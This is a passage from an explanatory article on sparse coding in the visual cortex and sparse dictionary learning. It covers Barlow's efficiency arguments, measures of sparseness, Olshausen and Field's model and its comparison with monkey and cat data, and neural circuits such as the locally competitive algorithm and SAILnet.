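# Sparse coding in the visual cortex and sparse dictionary learning in machine learning

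## What does it mean for a brain or a network to represent something sparsely?

In sparse coding, each item, such as an image, strongly activates only a few units out of a large set, and different items activate different units. The units can be nerve cells or numbers inside a computer program. Neuroscientists adopted the idea to explain how the brain processes input from the eyes, and in 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that a program that represents photographs with few active units learns patterns much like those that real visual cells respond to most strongly. Machine learning researchers now use closely related mathematics, in a tool called a sparse autoencoder, to break the activity inside artificial neural networks into parts that people can interpret.

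### Cells, units and what drives them

A neuron is a cell that sends signals as brief electrical pulses, called spikes or action potentials. A given neuron's spikes all look much alike, so the information must lie in when and how often it spikes. Neuroscientists usually summarize this activity as a firing rate, in spikes per second. Visual signals travel from the retina along the optic nerve, through a relay deep in the brain, to the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first area of the cerebral cortex to receive them.

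A V1 neuron responds to a small patch of the visual field, and only to some patterns within it. The patch and the pattern together are the neuron's receptive field. Many V1 neurons fire strongly only for an elongated shape, such as a line, an edge or a grating, whose orientation, width and apparent depth each fall within a fairly narrow range (Földiák, 2002, *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*). Simple cells, which David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described in cats around 1960, have receptive fields that one can draw as a picture, with strips where light raises the firing rate beside strips where light lowers it. Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011), in *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons*, distinguish small unoriented blobs, striped patches and long edge detectors among the receptive fields of macaque simple cells. A rough model of a simple cell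 lays the picture over the image, multiplies the two point by point, adds up the products and takes the total, if positive, as the firing rate. Complex cells, the other main type in V1, respond to a suitable edge almost anywhere in their patch, so no single picture predicts their responses.

A unit in an artificial neural network does nearly the same calculation. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and passes the total through a simple function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. With weights 2 and −4, the inputs 3 and 1 give 6 − 4 = 2, while the inputs 1 and 1 give −2, which becomes 0. The output is called the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers, and the list of activations in one layer is the network's representation of the input at that stage.

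### Local, dense and sparse codes

Suppose there are 100 units, each either on or off. In a local code, each item has its own unit. A computer keyboard works this way, with one key per character (leaving out Shift and Control). In a dense code, about half the units are on for any item, and only the whole pattern identifies it. Seven-bit ASCII, in which computers store those same characters, is a dense code. A sparse code lies in between, with perhaps five of the 100 units on at a time.

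The choice of code affects how many things the units can represent. With 100 units, a local code can label 100 items. Activating exactly five units at a time gives about 75 million patterns, and allowing every pattern gives 2¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10³⁰. The other rows in the table below are Földiák's ratings.

| | Local | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct patterns (100 units) | 100 | about 75 million | about 10³⁰ |
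| Associations a memory can store | limited | high | low |
| Speed of learning | very fast | fast | slow |
| Generalisation to new items | none | good | good |
| Interference between items | none | controlled | strong |
| Tolerance of damaged units | none | high | very high |
| Items shown at the same time | unlimited | several | one |

Most of a dense code's capacity is useless, since about 40 on-off neurons are enough to give every moment of a human life its own pattern (Földiák and Endres, 2008, *Sparse coding*). Dense codes are also hard to read. A neuron further along the pathway can do little more than compute a weighted sum of its inputs, and such a sum can implement a much larger share of the possible input-output rules when the input is sparse. With a dense input, the same rule may need several layers and long training. A local code is trivially easy to read, but what an animal learns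 about one item doesn't carry over to others. This is a serious defect because an animal with good eyesight hardly ever sees exactly the same scene twice.

The last row is less obvious. Two keys pressed together on a keyboard still give two readable letters, but two dense patterns laid over each other usually can't be separated. Sparse patterns can still be read after a limited amount of overlaying. If one item turns on units 1 and 2 and another turns on units 3 and 4, the combination also contains the pattern "1 and 3", which may belong to an item that is not there. Földiák calls these accidental readings "ghost" items.

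### Barlow's efficient coding

The best-known argument for having few active units goes back to Horace Barlow, a Cambridge physiologist, who started from the fact that sensory messages are highly redundant, meaning that much of their content could be guessed from the rest. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages* (1961), he proposed that each relay on the way into the brain recodes its input to remove redundancy while losing little information. He treated the number of fibres as fixed and the average number of spikes as variable, so recoding meant reducing that average, which he called "economy of impulses". Common inputs get outputs with few spikes, and rare inputs get outputs with many.

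Barlow's smallest example has two fibres, A and B, entering a relay and two fibres, X and Y, leaving it. If neither input fires in 70 of 100 moments, both fire in 20, A fires alone in 8 and B fires alone in 2, then copying A to X and B to Y takes 50 spikes. A more economical code uses silence for "neither", X alone for "both", Y alone for "A without B", and both outputs for the rare "B without A". This code uses 32 spikes, and anyone who knows it can still recover the input exactly. Y now fires exactly when A and B differ, so it signals a relation between the inputs, and a physiologist who tested it with A or B alone would describe it badly. Barlow also speculated, "for entertainment only", that at the highest level a very few neurons, perhaps one, might represent everything a person experiences at an instant.

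Forty years later, Barlow took back part of the argument. The two human optic nerves contain about 2 million fibres, while V1 alone has something like a billion neurons. A system designed for compression would hardly expand its channel five-hundredfold. In *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001), he concluded that minimising the number of neurons had been the wrong idea, but that minimising the number of *active* neurons was still a good one, mainly because it helps with learning rather than compression. An animal that learns must keep track of how often things happen. In a dense code, each neuron is active for many different things, so no single place in the brain holds a clean count of any of them. In the simpler of two models he cites, counting R different states reliably takes about R units, although log₂ R units are enough to tell the states apart. For 1,000 states, that means about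 1,000 units to count them and 10 to tell them apart.

The brain's limited energy supply provides a separate argument for sparse coding. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, compared the energy a spike uses in a human cortical neuron with the energy the cortex gets from glucose, and found that the cortex can sustain an average of only 0.16 spikes per second per neuron. If a strong signal means 10 spikes in a fifth of a second, only one neuron in 312 can be sending one at any moment. *Synaptic E-I Balance Underlies Efficient Neural Coding* calls the estimate incorrect because it relies on energy figures for spikes in cold-blooded animals, and mammalian spikes use less energy. For the same reason, *Action Potential Energy Efficiency Varies Among Neuron Types in Vertebrates and Invertebrates* raises the average rate that rat cortex can sustain from 4 to 6.8 spikes per second.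 The correction is valid, but it changes Lennie's conclusion less than "incorrect" suggests. In Lennie's estimate, carrying the pulse through the cell accounts for about 39% of the energy a spike uses, and most of the rest is used at synapses, the junctions between neurons. Even if the pulse used no energy, the share of neurons that could send a strong signal at once would rise only to about one in 190. Lennie's other assumptions matter more. The most generous set gives an average of 0.94 spikes per second, enough for about one neuron in 50.

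None of this proves that the cortex saves energy by silencing cells. In *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022) restricted the food of mice and recorded from their visual cortex. The neurons used 29% less energy at their synapses but spiked about as often as before. Their tuning to orientation became 32% broader, making their coding less precise. Theorists have also stopped treating redundancy as pure waste. In *Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding*, Koren and Panzeri (2026) distinguish three demands on a neural code: small encoding error, low energy use, and signals that later neurons can pick up reliably. Signals are picked up more reliably when neurons fire together, which is a form of redundancy. In mice making perceptual decisions, such correlations reduced the information in the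 population but were stronger when the mice chose correctly.

The energy argument for sparsity mostly doesn't apply to artificial networks, because ordinary hardware uses as much energy to compute a zero as any other number. The arguments about learning and ease of reading still apply.

### Dictionaries, atoms and codes

To turn "few active units" into mathematics, one has to say what the units stand for. Let the input x be a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a small image. A dictionary is a learned set of patterns d₁, d₂, …, dₖ, each a list of the same length as x. Each pattern is an atom. The input is then approximately a weighted sum of atoms:

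x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₖdₖ

The coefficients a₁, …, aₖ are the amounts of each atom in this input, and the list of them is its code. The code is sparse if most of the coefficients are zero or close to zero.

A dictionary is overcomplete if it has more atoms than the input has dimensions, so many codes can fit the same input. Suppose an image has two pixels, both with brightness 1, and the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The codes (1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) all rebuild the image perfectly, but (0, 0, 1) is the sparsest because it uses only one atom. Modellers of V1 like overcomplete dictionaries partly because of the anatomy. Zylberberg and colleagues, for example, gave their model six times as many units as pixels to mimic the expansion between the relay and the cortex. There is also reason to expect sparse codes to work because, as Földiák and Endres argue, a fairly small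 number of objects and positions caused the image, even though it may have millions of pixels.

### Measuring sparseness

Population sparseness concerns one stimulus and asks how few units respond strongly to it. Lifetime sparseness concerns one unit and asks how few stimuli drive it strongly. The standard formula serves for both. Alessandro Treves and Edmund Rolls devised the ratio at its core, and William Vinje and Jack Gallant rescaled it:

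S = (1 − (mean r)² / mean(r²)) / (1 − 1/n)

For population sparseness, r runs over the responses of n units to one stimulus. For lifetime sparseness, it runs over one unit's responses to n stimuli. When all the responses are equal, the square of the mean equals the mean of the squares, and S is 0. When a single response is above zero, the ratio drops to 1/n, and the denominator brings S to exactly 1. (Some papers print the bare ratio, in which case a *low* number means sparse.)

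Here are four units whose rates always add up to 8, next to the simplest alternative, the share of units that are silent:

| Rates | (mean r)² | mean(r²) | S | Share silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 6, 2, 0, 0 | 4 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 8, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 16 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 7.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 4 | 13.72 | 0.94 | 0 |

The two measures disagree sharply in the bottom row, where one unit produces nearly all the activity, so S is close to 1, but no unit is silent. Real neurons often fire a little for no visible reason, so counting the active ones requires a threshold. Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, point out that a higher threshold makes the same activity look sparser. Users of sparse autoencoders usually count active units, since most units there are exactly zero. S doesn't depend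 on the total amount of firing. Rates of 60, 20, 0 and 0 also give 0.8, with ten times as many spikes, so a high S doesn't show that a code uses little energy.

Lifetime and population sparseness can take opposite extreme values. If four neurons all fire equally for one picture in a hundred and are silent for the rest, each has a lifetime sparseness of 1, but the population sparseness for that picture is 0. If instead one neuron fires equally for every picture and the other three never fire, population sparseness is 1 for every picture, but the active neuron has a lifetime sparseness of 0. The difference matters for the evidence from brains because an experimenter with one electrode can measure lifetime sparseness, whereas measuring population sparseness requires the responses of many cells to the same stimulus. No agreed value of S separates sparse from dense, so a claim that one code is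 sparser than another is firmer than a claim that a code is sparse.

### Whose units are sparse?

Measures of sparseness don't depend on what the units stand for. Földiák compares a hypothetical code that assigns each item a small random set of units with one in which each unit represents a meaningful property of the item. The two codes can be equally sparse, but only the meaningful one lets the overlap between two patterns reflect how the items resemble each other, and only that code allows an animal to apply what it knows to something new.

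In the sparse coding hypothesis for V1, the units are the cells themselves, with a simple cell's firing rate serving as a coefficient and its receptive field reflecting an atom. Physiologists can test this by recording from the cells. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, is a second, smaller network that researchers train to reconstruct an existing network's activations from a few active units. Researchers add these units and train them to be sparse, so their sparseness does not show that the original network represents anything sparsely. Researchers still need to test whether the added units pick out anything that the original network uses.

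## Why does a dictionary learned from photographs resemble cells in the visual cortex?

By the mid-1990s, several groups had trained learning programs on photographs of nature, hoping to obtain patterns like the receptive fields of simple cells. Those fields are localised (each covers a small patch), oriented, and bandpass (each responds to a limited range of stripe widths). No program had produced a full set of patterns with all three properties. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, produced such a set by requiring only that the atoms rebuild the image and that few coefficients be large.

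### The cost of a code

Olshausen and Field treated an image patch x as a weighted sum of atoms and gave every possible code a cost:

E = ‖x − (a₁d₁ + … + aₖdₖ)‖² + λ[S(a₁/σ) + … + S(aₖ/σ)]

The first term is the squared difference between the patch and its reconstruction, summed over all pixels. The second adds a penalty for each coefficient. The constant σ sets the scale on which a coefficient counts as large, and λ sets how much accuracy the program gives up for sparseness. They tried three penalty functions S(u), namely |u|, log(1 + u²) and −exp(−u²), and got qualitatively similar results with all three.

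These penalties are lower when activity is concentrated in one coefficient than when it is spread over several. If σ is 1, the logarithmic penalty for the coefficients (2, 0) is log 5, or 1.61. For (1.41, 1.41), which has the same sum of squares, it is 2 log 3, or 2.20. The penalty also determines which code is chosen when several fit equally well. In the earlier example, the two-pixel image (1, 1) was built from the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If the third atom is shortened to the same length as the others, the penalty |u| is 1.41 for the diagonal atom alone, 2 for the two single-pixel atoms together, and 1.71 for an even mixture of the two solutions. Atom lengths have to be controlled because a program could otherwise reduce the penalty by making its atoms longer and its coefficients smaller, without making the code sparser. Olshausen and Field prevented this by adjusting each atom's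 length to keep the variance of its coefficient constant.

The function E also follows from probability theory. Suppose each patch is a weighted sum of atoms plus a little Gaussian noise, with the coefficients drawn independently from some distribution. This distribution gives the prior, the probability of a code before seeing the image. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the image given the code. The negative logarithm of this product is E, apart from constants, where the squared error comes from the noise and the penalty from the prior. The code that minimizes E is therefore the most probable one given the image. The penalty |u| corresponds to a Laplace distribution and log(1 + u²) to a Cauchy distribution. Both peak at zero and have heavier tails than a Gaussian, so most coefficients should be small and a few very large.

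### Inference and learning

The program alternates between two steps. In inference, it holds the dictionary fixed and searches for the cheapest code for one patch. Up to constant factors, each coefficient aᵢ changes at the rate

bᵢ − Σⱼ Cᵢⱼaⱼ − (λ/σ)S′(aᵢ/σ)

until it settles. Here bᵢ measures how well atom i matches the patch: multiply the two point by point and add up the products. Cᵢⱼ is the same calculation for atoms i and j, and S′ is the slope of the penalty. A good match raises the coefficient, active atoms that overlap with atom i lower it, and the penalty pulls it towards zero. The middle term produces what statisticians call explaining away, in which one active unit suppresses others that could have accounted for the same part of the input. Olshausen and Field pointed out that a network of units with local connections could do this calculation.

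In the learning step, the program holds the codes fixed and changes each atom in proportion to the average of aᵢ(x − x̂), where x̂ is the reconstruction. If the reconstruction is too dark at some pixel, every atom with a positive coefficient becomes slightly brighter there, and an atom with twice the coefficient changes twice as much. The program then infers new codes using the updated dictionary. Neither step specifies edges, orientations or positions.

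### Why principal components fail

Principal component analysis, a standard method for finding structure in data, had already failed at this task. It finds the direction along which the patches vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variance, and so on. It uses only the covariance, which records how each *pair* of pixels varies together. In photographs, the covariance of two pixels depends mainly on how far apart they are and hardly at all on where they are. The pattern of covariance is therefore about the same in every small region, so the components spread across the whole patch.

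Olshausen and Field computed all 64 principal components of 8 × 8 patches, and the vast majority resembled no known cortical receptive field. The first few did look oriented, but noise with the same mixture of coarse and fine detail as the photographs, and no edges, gave components that looked identical. An edge consists of many waves lining up at one place, and pairwise statistics don't capture that alignment. The same limit applies to colour. *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes* (2026) plots the data along principal components and reveals heavy tails, but the components can't model those tails, so the paper uses sparse coding instead.

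### What the program learned

Olshausen and Field tested the program on artificial images whose atoms they knew. They built one set from a few bright pixels, another from a few gratings, and a third from a few small, overlapping striped patches. Starting from random patterns, the program recovered the right atoms each time. This is good evidence that the method finds sparse components when the data consist of them, but the same check can't be done on photographs because their atoms aren't known in advance.

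For the main experiment they used ten photographs, each 512 × 512 pixels, of natural surroundings in the American Northwest. They first filtered the images, because coarse detail contributes most of the variance in a photograph and would otherwise dominate the squared error. The filter also removed the very finest detail, which the square pixel grid distorts. The program then learned 192 atoms from patches of 16 × 16 pixels, updating them after every 100 patches, and reached a stable dictionary after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 presentations. (The dictionary has fewer atoms than the 256 pixels in a patch. But the filtering leaves a patch with fewer than 256 meaningful dimensions, and those are what count for overcompleteness.)

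Nearly all the atoms were localised, oriented and selective for scale, and together they covered the range of positions, orientations and scales. Their average bandwidth was 1.1 octaves, against about 1.5 in simple cells. An octave is a doubling, so the widest stripes that suit a typical atom are about 2.1 times as wide as the narrowest, and about 2.8 times as wide for a typical cell. The atoms were also stubbier, with a length 1.3 times their width, compared with about 2 times in cells. The paper describes the atoms and cells as "reasonably similar", which is fair given these differences.

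The code also became sparser. Entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify a coefficient, fell from 4.6 before training to 4.0 after. Kurtosis, which measures how peaked and heavy-tailed a distribution is and equals zero for a bell curve, rose from 7 to 20. The random atoms used before training already gave a kurtosis of 7 because inference with a sparseness penalty makes the coefficients of any dictionary somewhat sparse, so only the rise from 7 to 20 reflects what the program learned about photographs. The reconstruction error was 10% of the image variance.

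An atom differs slightly from a receptive field. The atom is what a unit adds to the reconstruction, whereas a physiologist maps a receptive field by recording what changes the unit's response. In sparse coding, that response also depends on competition from other units. Olshausen and Field therefore mapped their units with small spots, as an experimenter would, and obtained fields very similar to the atoms. They left as open problems the other response properties of simple cells, such as a preference for one direction of motion, and the more complicated responses of neurons at later stages of the visual pathway.

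They also thought the main result was unsurprising, since natural images contain localised, oriented structure and the program had found it. This modest explanation leaves open how much of the result is due to sparse coding and how much to the photographs.

### More atoms than dimensions

Olshausen and Field (1997) analyzed overcomplete dictionaries in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*. The atoms in such a dictionary overlap, and some are combinations of others. Sparse inference uses only the atoms needed to represent a given image, so a unit's response is no longer a simple weighted sum of the pixels.

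In the two-pixel example, with the penalty |u| and a very small λ, the image (1, 0) gives the unit for atom (1, 0) a coefficient of 1. As the second pixel brightens from 0 to 1, the diagonal atom takes over and the first unit's coefficient falls from 1 to 0, even though its atom is blank at that pixel. Darkening the second pixel below zero leaves the first unit unchanged. No weighted sum of the pixels can fall when a pixel brightens yet stay the same when it darkens. Olshausen and Field offered such effects as a possible explanation for the weak nonlinearities of real simple cells, and *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* also uses them to predict how units should interact when an animal views natural scenes.

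*V1 and information coding* also uses overcompleteness to argue against the whole approach. It argues that the retina already removes much of the pairwise redundancy in images, and that the remaining redundancy carries much of the useful information about objects. On this view, V1, with its overcomplete representation, is unlikely to exist to make coding more efficient. This is an argument against compression as the purpose of V1, but it is weaker against Barlow's later position that having few active neurons makes the structure of the input easier to learn from.

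### Comparing the shapes with monkey cells

"Localised, oriented and bandpass" is a loose standard, and Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, applied a stricter one. He showed anaesthetised macaques rapid sequences of gratings and worked out each cell's receptive field from the gratings that preceded its spikes. He kept 70 cells after discarding those whose recordings might have been blurred by eye movements. He fitted each field with a Gabor function, a patch of stripes that fades out with distance from the centre, and measured the patch's width and length in stripe cycles. A field much smaller than one cycle is a single blob, while a wide one has many alternating stripes.

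The monkey cells' receptive fields ranged from blobs to patterns with several strips. Olshausen's 2001 version of the sparse coding model mostly produced fields with more strips than the cells had, and almost no blobs. So did independent component analysis (ICA), a related method that looks for statistically independent coefficients and normally uses no more atoms than there are input dimensions. The sparse coding model's fields did match those of the sharply tuned cells in one detail, as both tended to have a light strip beside a dark one instead of a symmetrical arrangement.

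Ringach published his measurements as a benchmark and did not conclude that sparse coding was wrong. The shapes a model learns depend on the images, how its designer filters them, and the optimisation algorithm, and nobody had explored those choices thoroughly.

Four years later, Rehn and Sommer (2006), in *A network that uses few active neurones to code visual input*, traced the misfit to the penalty. The smooth penalty in the original program keeps most coefficients small but lets many units stay slightly active. Rehn and Sommer replaced it with the same penalty θ for every active unit, however weak, and halved the squared error term. With atoms of length 1, a unit with coefficient a can reduce the error term by at most a²/2, so activating it lowers the total only if |a| is greater than √(2θ). At their setting of θ = 0.31, the threshold is 0.79, and smaller coefficients are set to zero.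 Finding the best set of active units is a hard combinatorial problem, which their network solves approximately.

This network, trained on 16 × 16 patches with three times as many units as input dimensions, learned blobs, edge detectors and fields with many strips. The spread of shapes closely matched that of 146 monkey cells. With the same number of units, the original penalty gave mostly edge detectors. Rehn and Sommer attribute the difference to far fewer units taking part in coding any one patch, so that each atom learns from a small, tightly selected sample of patches. The hard limit also gave more accurate reconstructions than deleting the weak coefficients from an ordinary sparse code and readjusting the rest, for the same number of active units.

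Rehn and Sommer call the match a prediction, which slightly overstates it, because they tried values of θ over several orders of magnitude and kept the one whose receptive fields best matched the monkey data. They gave the original model the same freedom and it still didn't produce the blobs, so the comparison between the two penalties is fair. But it doesn't show that the number of active units is the only thing that matters, since even the penalty |u| can give a similar variety of shapes when there are about four times as many atoms as pixels.

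### Animals reared with abnormal input

Researchers designing a model of V1 already know what the receptive fields should look like, and can adjust penalties and filters until they appear. A harder test is to change the input and see whether the model's receptive fields change as the animals' do. In *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes*, Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill (2013) gathered decades of experiments on cats reared with abnormal vision, altered pairs of image patches to imitate what each eye had received, and trained three sparse models on them. In the model they report most fully, a product of experts, 17% of units were monocular (responding to only one eye) after training on normal input.

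| Rearing | Cats | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes of one orientation in both eyes | too many cells prefer that orientation, by 60% to sixfold | too many units prefer that orientation |
| Horizontal stripes in one eye, vertical in the other | 53% of cells monocular in one study; 25–35% binocular in another | 31% monocular |
| One eye covered | 1 cell in 84 responded to that eye in an early study | no unit preferred that eye |
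| Eyes covered in turn | 55% monocular in one study, 91% in another | 89% monocular |
| One eye covered most of the time | half an hour a day with both eyes preserved moderate acuity | 10% normal input restored many responses to the covered eye |
| Eyes misaligned | about 80% monocular, none strongly binocular | 2% strongly binocular |

The change is in the right direction in every row, but its size is harder to judge because the experiments often disagree with each other and the models' effects depend on how strongly their designers filter the input. When the two eyes saw different stripes, the models clearly produced too few monocular units. The three models diverged only when one eye saw little. In that case ICA recovered much less well than the other two, perhaps because it had half as many units and used them for the most common input.

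These results support the idea that experience tunes receptive fields to the statistics of what an animal sees, but they can't show that experience creates the fields. Simple-cell receptive fields exist before an animal opens its eyes, and animals reared in the dark still have them to a significant degree. Evolution may have supplied part of the structure that the program learns from 400,000 patches, and waves of spontaneous activity in the retina may provide some training before birth or before the eyes open.

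### Other procedures that give the same filters

Hunt and colleagues took the agreement among their three models as a sign that sparsity itself was responsible, rather than the details of an algorithm. Saxe, Bhand and colleagues had already made a broader comparison in *Unsupervised learning models of primary cortical receptive fields and receptive field plasticity* (2011), training about 60,000 models of five kinds: sparse coding, ICA, an early type of sparse autoencoder, restricted Boltzmann machines (a probabilistic network) and K-means, which assigns each input to the nearest of a set of prototypes. All five learned simple-cell-like filters from photographs, but not the blobs. When the researchers imitated an experiment in which kittens wore goggles that let through mainly one orientation, all five learned too many filters for that orientation.

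Saxe and colleagues also tested the five algorithms on touch. Volunteers in latex gloves grasped objects dusted with white powder, and photographs of 1,248 grasps recorded where the hand had made contact. The algorithms learned receptive fields confined to single fingers, like those of neurons in the part of a monkey's cortex that handles touch. When the team joined the glove's middle and ring fingers and collected 782 more grasps, the algorithms learned fields that spanned both fingers, like those of neurons in monkeys whose fingers have been surgically joined. None of the five algorithms behaved in a qualitatively different way from the rest in any setting. Saxe and colleagues attribute this to the fact that all five are designed to find a sparse representation that preserves information about the input.

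Even that turns out to be more than the filters require. Brito and Gerstner (2016), in *Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle in receptive field formation*, reduced sparse coding to a single unit. Let w be its atom and y its coefficient. With no other units to compete with, inference gives y = g(w·x), where w·x is the match between atom and patch and g is a threshold-like function that depends on the penalty. The learning step changes w in proportion to xy − wy². The second part only rescales the atom, so what shapes it is

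Δw ∝ x g(w·x)

This is a Hebbian rule with a nonlinear function, g, which means it strengthens a connection when the cells on both sides are active together. ICA and several standard models of how synapses change lead to rules of the same form with other functions in place of g. For a large class of these functions, the rule on average moves w towards a pattern whose match with the input has a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that it matches most patches poorly and a few very well. In photographs, such patterns are localised edges.

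Brito and Gerstner tried ten functions on photographs that they had filtered to remove pairwise correlations. Seven gave localised, oriented filters, including the functions for sparse coding and ICA, the cube function, and an upside-down sine wave, which is not a realistic model of a neuron. Reversing the sign of any of the seven gave random-looking patterns. The three that failed were a straight line, which can only pick up variance, and two functions symmetrical about zero.

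A single neuron learning alone learns an edge detector, even though it has no overcomplete dictionary and no population in which few units are active. Competition between neurons is still needed to make them learn different edges and cover the image. The choice of prior mattered little, and the learned coefficients generally did not follow the distribution that the prior assumed, which weakens any claim that the program finds edges because its prior describes photographs correctly. The number of units and the filtering of the images affected the exact shapes of the learned filters more than the learning rule did. If so, part of the disagreement over blob-shaped and strip-shaped filters is about preprocessing.

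Goals other than sparseness can also produce similar filters. Rao and Ballard (1998), in *Development of localized oriented receptive fields by learning a translation-invariant code*, obtained them by training a model to keep its representation of an image the same when the image shifts. *On sources to variabilities of simple cells in the primary visual cortex* (2025) builds on a theory that derives the shapes of simple-cell receptive fields without training images, from requirements on how cells should respond when an image undergoes a geometric transformation such as a change of size.

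AlexNet, the image classifier that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, also has striped, oriented filters and blobs of colour in its first layer, although its designers trained it to label objects and did not penalise active units. They did build in the filters' locality by connecting each first-layer unit to a small square of pixels. *On How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields* (2024) examines networks in which every unit begins with a connection to every pixel. After repeated rounds of training and deleting the smallest weights, each unit's surviving connections cluster in one region. The deletions make the weights sparse, but the training includes no term that makes the activity sparse. *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (2025) finds localised fields even in networks trained without any sparseness or efficiency objective.

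The resemblance between atoms and simple cells is therefore strong evidence that V1 is suited to statistics of natural scenes beyond pairwise correlations. It is weak evidence that V1 minimises Olshausen and Field's loss function, because their two objectives are sufficient but not necessary to produce such filters.

Learning filters that match cells more closely is unlikely to settle the matter on its own. Hunt and colleagues propose rearing animals on noise in which each pixel's brightness comes independently from a heavy-tailed distribution. Trained on this noise, their model learns tiny spots instead of edges, even when natural scenes make up half of its input. Gaussian noise has much less effect. If the animals' cells came to respond to such spots, that would be evidence against theories that derive edge detectors from geometry alone. But a lone Hebbian neuron should learn the spots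 too, since single pixels are the heavy-tailed patterns in that noise. Under sparse coding, a cell should also fall silent when another cell has already accounted for its part of the image, which a lone neuron would not do. Detecting this requires measuring how cells affect one another's responses.

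## How could a circuit of neurons choose which few units to use?

In a simple model, a V1 cell's response depends only on how well the image matches the cell's pattern. With an overcomplete dictionary, that match isn't enough to find a sparse code. For example, a dictionary could have three atoms of length 1, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), and the input could be (0.6, 0.8), which is exactly the third atom. The matches are 0.6, 0.8 and 1, because the first two atoms overlap with the third. If each unit's response equaled its match, the reconstruction would be (1.2, 1.6), twice the input.

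Raising every unit's threshold doesn't fix this. For the input (0.6, 0), the first unit's match is again 0.6, but now its atom is the right one to use. The unit should be active for this input but not for the earlier one, even though its match is the same, so its response must also depend on what the other units are doing.

Olshausen and Field's inference step already includes this dependence, in the form of explaining away. The name comes from reasoning about causes. A wet lawn suggests rain, but much less strongly if you know the sprinkler was on. In sparse coding, the atoms are the possible causes and the pixels are the evidence.

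### The locally competitive algorithm

In 2008 Christopher Rozell, Bruno Olshausen and two colleagues published a circuit whose units compete in this way, the locally competitive algorithm, or LCA. Olshausen, in *Sparse coding via thresholding and local competition in neural circuits*, describes it as many neuron-like elements that work in parallel and inhibit one another, usually in one direction only. Each unit has an internal state uᵢ, comparable to the voltage across a neuron's membrane, and an output aᵢ, comparable to its firing rate:

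τ duᵢ/dt = bᵢ − uᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cᵢⱼaⱼ

aᵢ = uᵢ − λ if uᵢ is above λ, and 0 otherwise

The match bᵢ pushes the state uᵢ up, and each active unit pushes it down by its own output times the overlap Cᵢⱼ. The term −uᵢ is a leak, which returns the state to zero when there is no input. A unit below the threshold λ has no output, so it does not inhibit other units. The time constant τ sets how fast the state changes.

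With λ = 0.1, the three-unit circuit settles here:

| Unit | Match | Inhibition | State | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ | 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | 0.06 | 0 |
| d₂ | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.08 | 0 |
| d₃ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

Only the third unit is active. For the other input, (0.6, 0), the circuit settles with only the first unit active, at 0.5. Both codes minimise half the squared error plus λ times the sum of the outputs. In the first case that total is 0.095, against 0.13 for the best code that uses only d₁ and d₂. The third unit's output is 0.9 instead of 1 because the λ term shrinks every active coefficient a little.

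The circuit takes a surprisingly long time to settle on a sparse code. If all three states start at zero, all three units soon become active, and after three time constants their outputs are about 0.20, 0.30 and 0.52. The reconstruction is already fairly close, at (0.51, 0.71), but the code isn't sparse. Only the penalty still favours the third atom, since reconstructing the input takes a total coefficient of 1 with d₃ but 1.4 with d₁ and d₂, and this difference shifts the outputs very slowly. The first unit becomes inactive after about 20 time constants and the second after about 22. With a time constant of 10 milliseconds, that is more than a fifth of a second, roughly as long as the eyes rest on one spot between movements.

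In *Convergence and Rate Analysis of Neural Networks for Sparse Approximation*, Balavoine, Romberg and Rozell (2011) analysed the LCA's convergence, which earlier results on such networks did not cover. The network reaches the minimum for the penalty used here, but a brain may act before then.

### Learning from local information

The LCA can find a code once the atoms and the inhibition between units are in place, but it doesn't explain how synapses could acquire the right strengths. The inhibition between two units has to equal the overlap of their atoms, so whenever an atom changes, many inhibitory synapses would have to change too. The rule for learning atoms has a similar problem, because it compares each pixel with the reconstruction, which depends on the outputs and atoms of all the units. A single synapse has no access to those.

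Zylberberg and colleagues designed their model, SAILnet (Sparse And Independent Local network), to avoid both problems. Its units are "leaky integrate-and-fire" neurons, a standard simplification in which a voltage builds up from the input, leaks away, and triggers a spike and a reset when it crosses a threshold. The network sees each image for five time constants and then changes according to three rules, where nᵢ is the number of spikes from unit i and p is a target of 0.05 spikes per image:

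- inhibition between units i and m changes in proportion to nᵢnₘ − p²
- the weight Qᵢₖ from pixel k to unit i changes in proportion to nᵢ(xₖ − nᵢQᵢₖ)
- the threshold of unit i changes in proportion to nᵢ − p

The last rule raises a unit's threshold after a spike and lowers it slightly after every image without one, so the unit eventually averages one spike per 20 images. The inhibition rule works the same way for pairs. If two units spike at most once per image, their mutual inhibition grows until they fire together in only one image out of 400, the rate expected if they were independent. Each change to a connection depends only on the activity at its two ends and its current strength.

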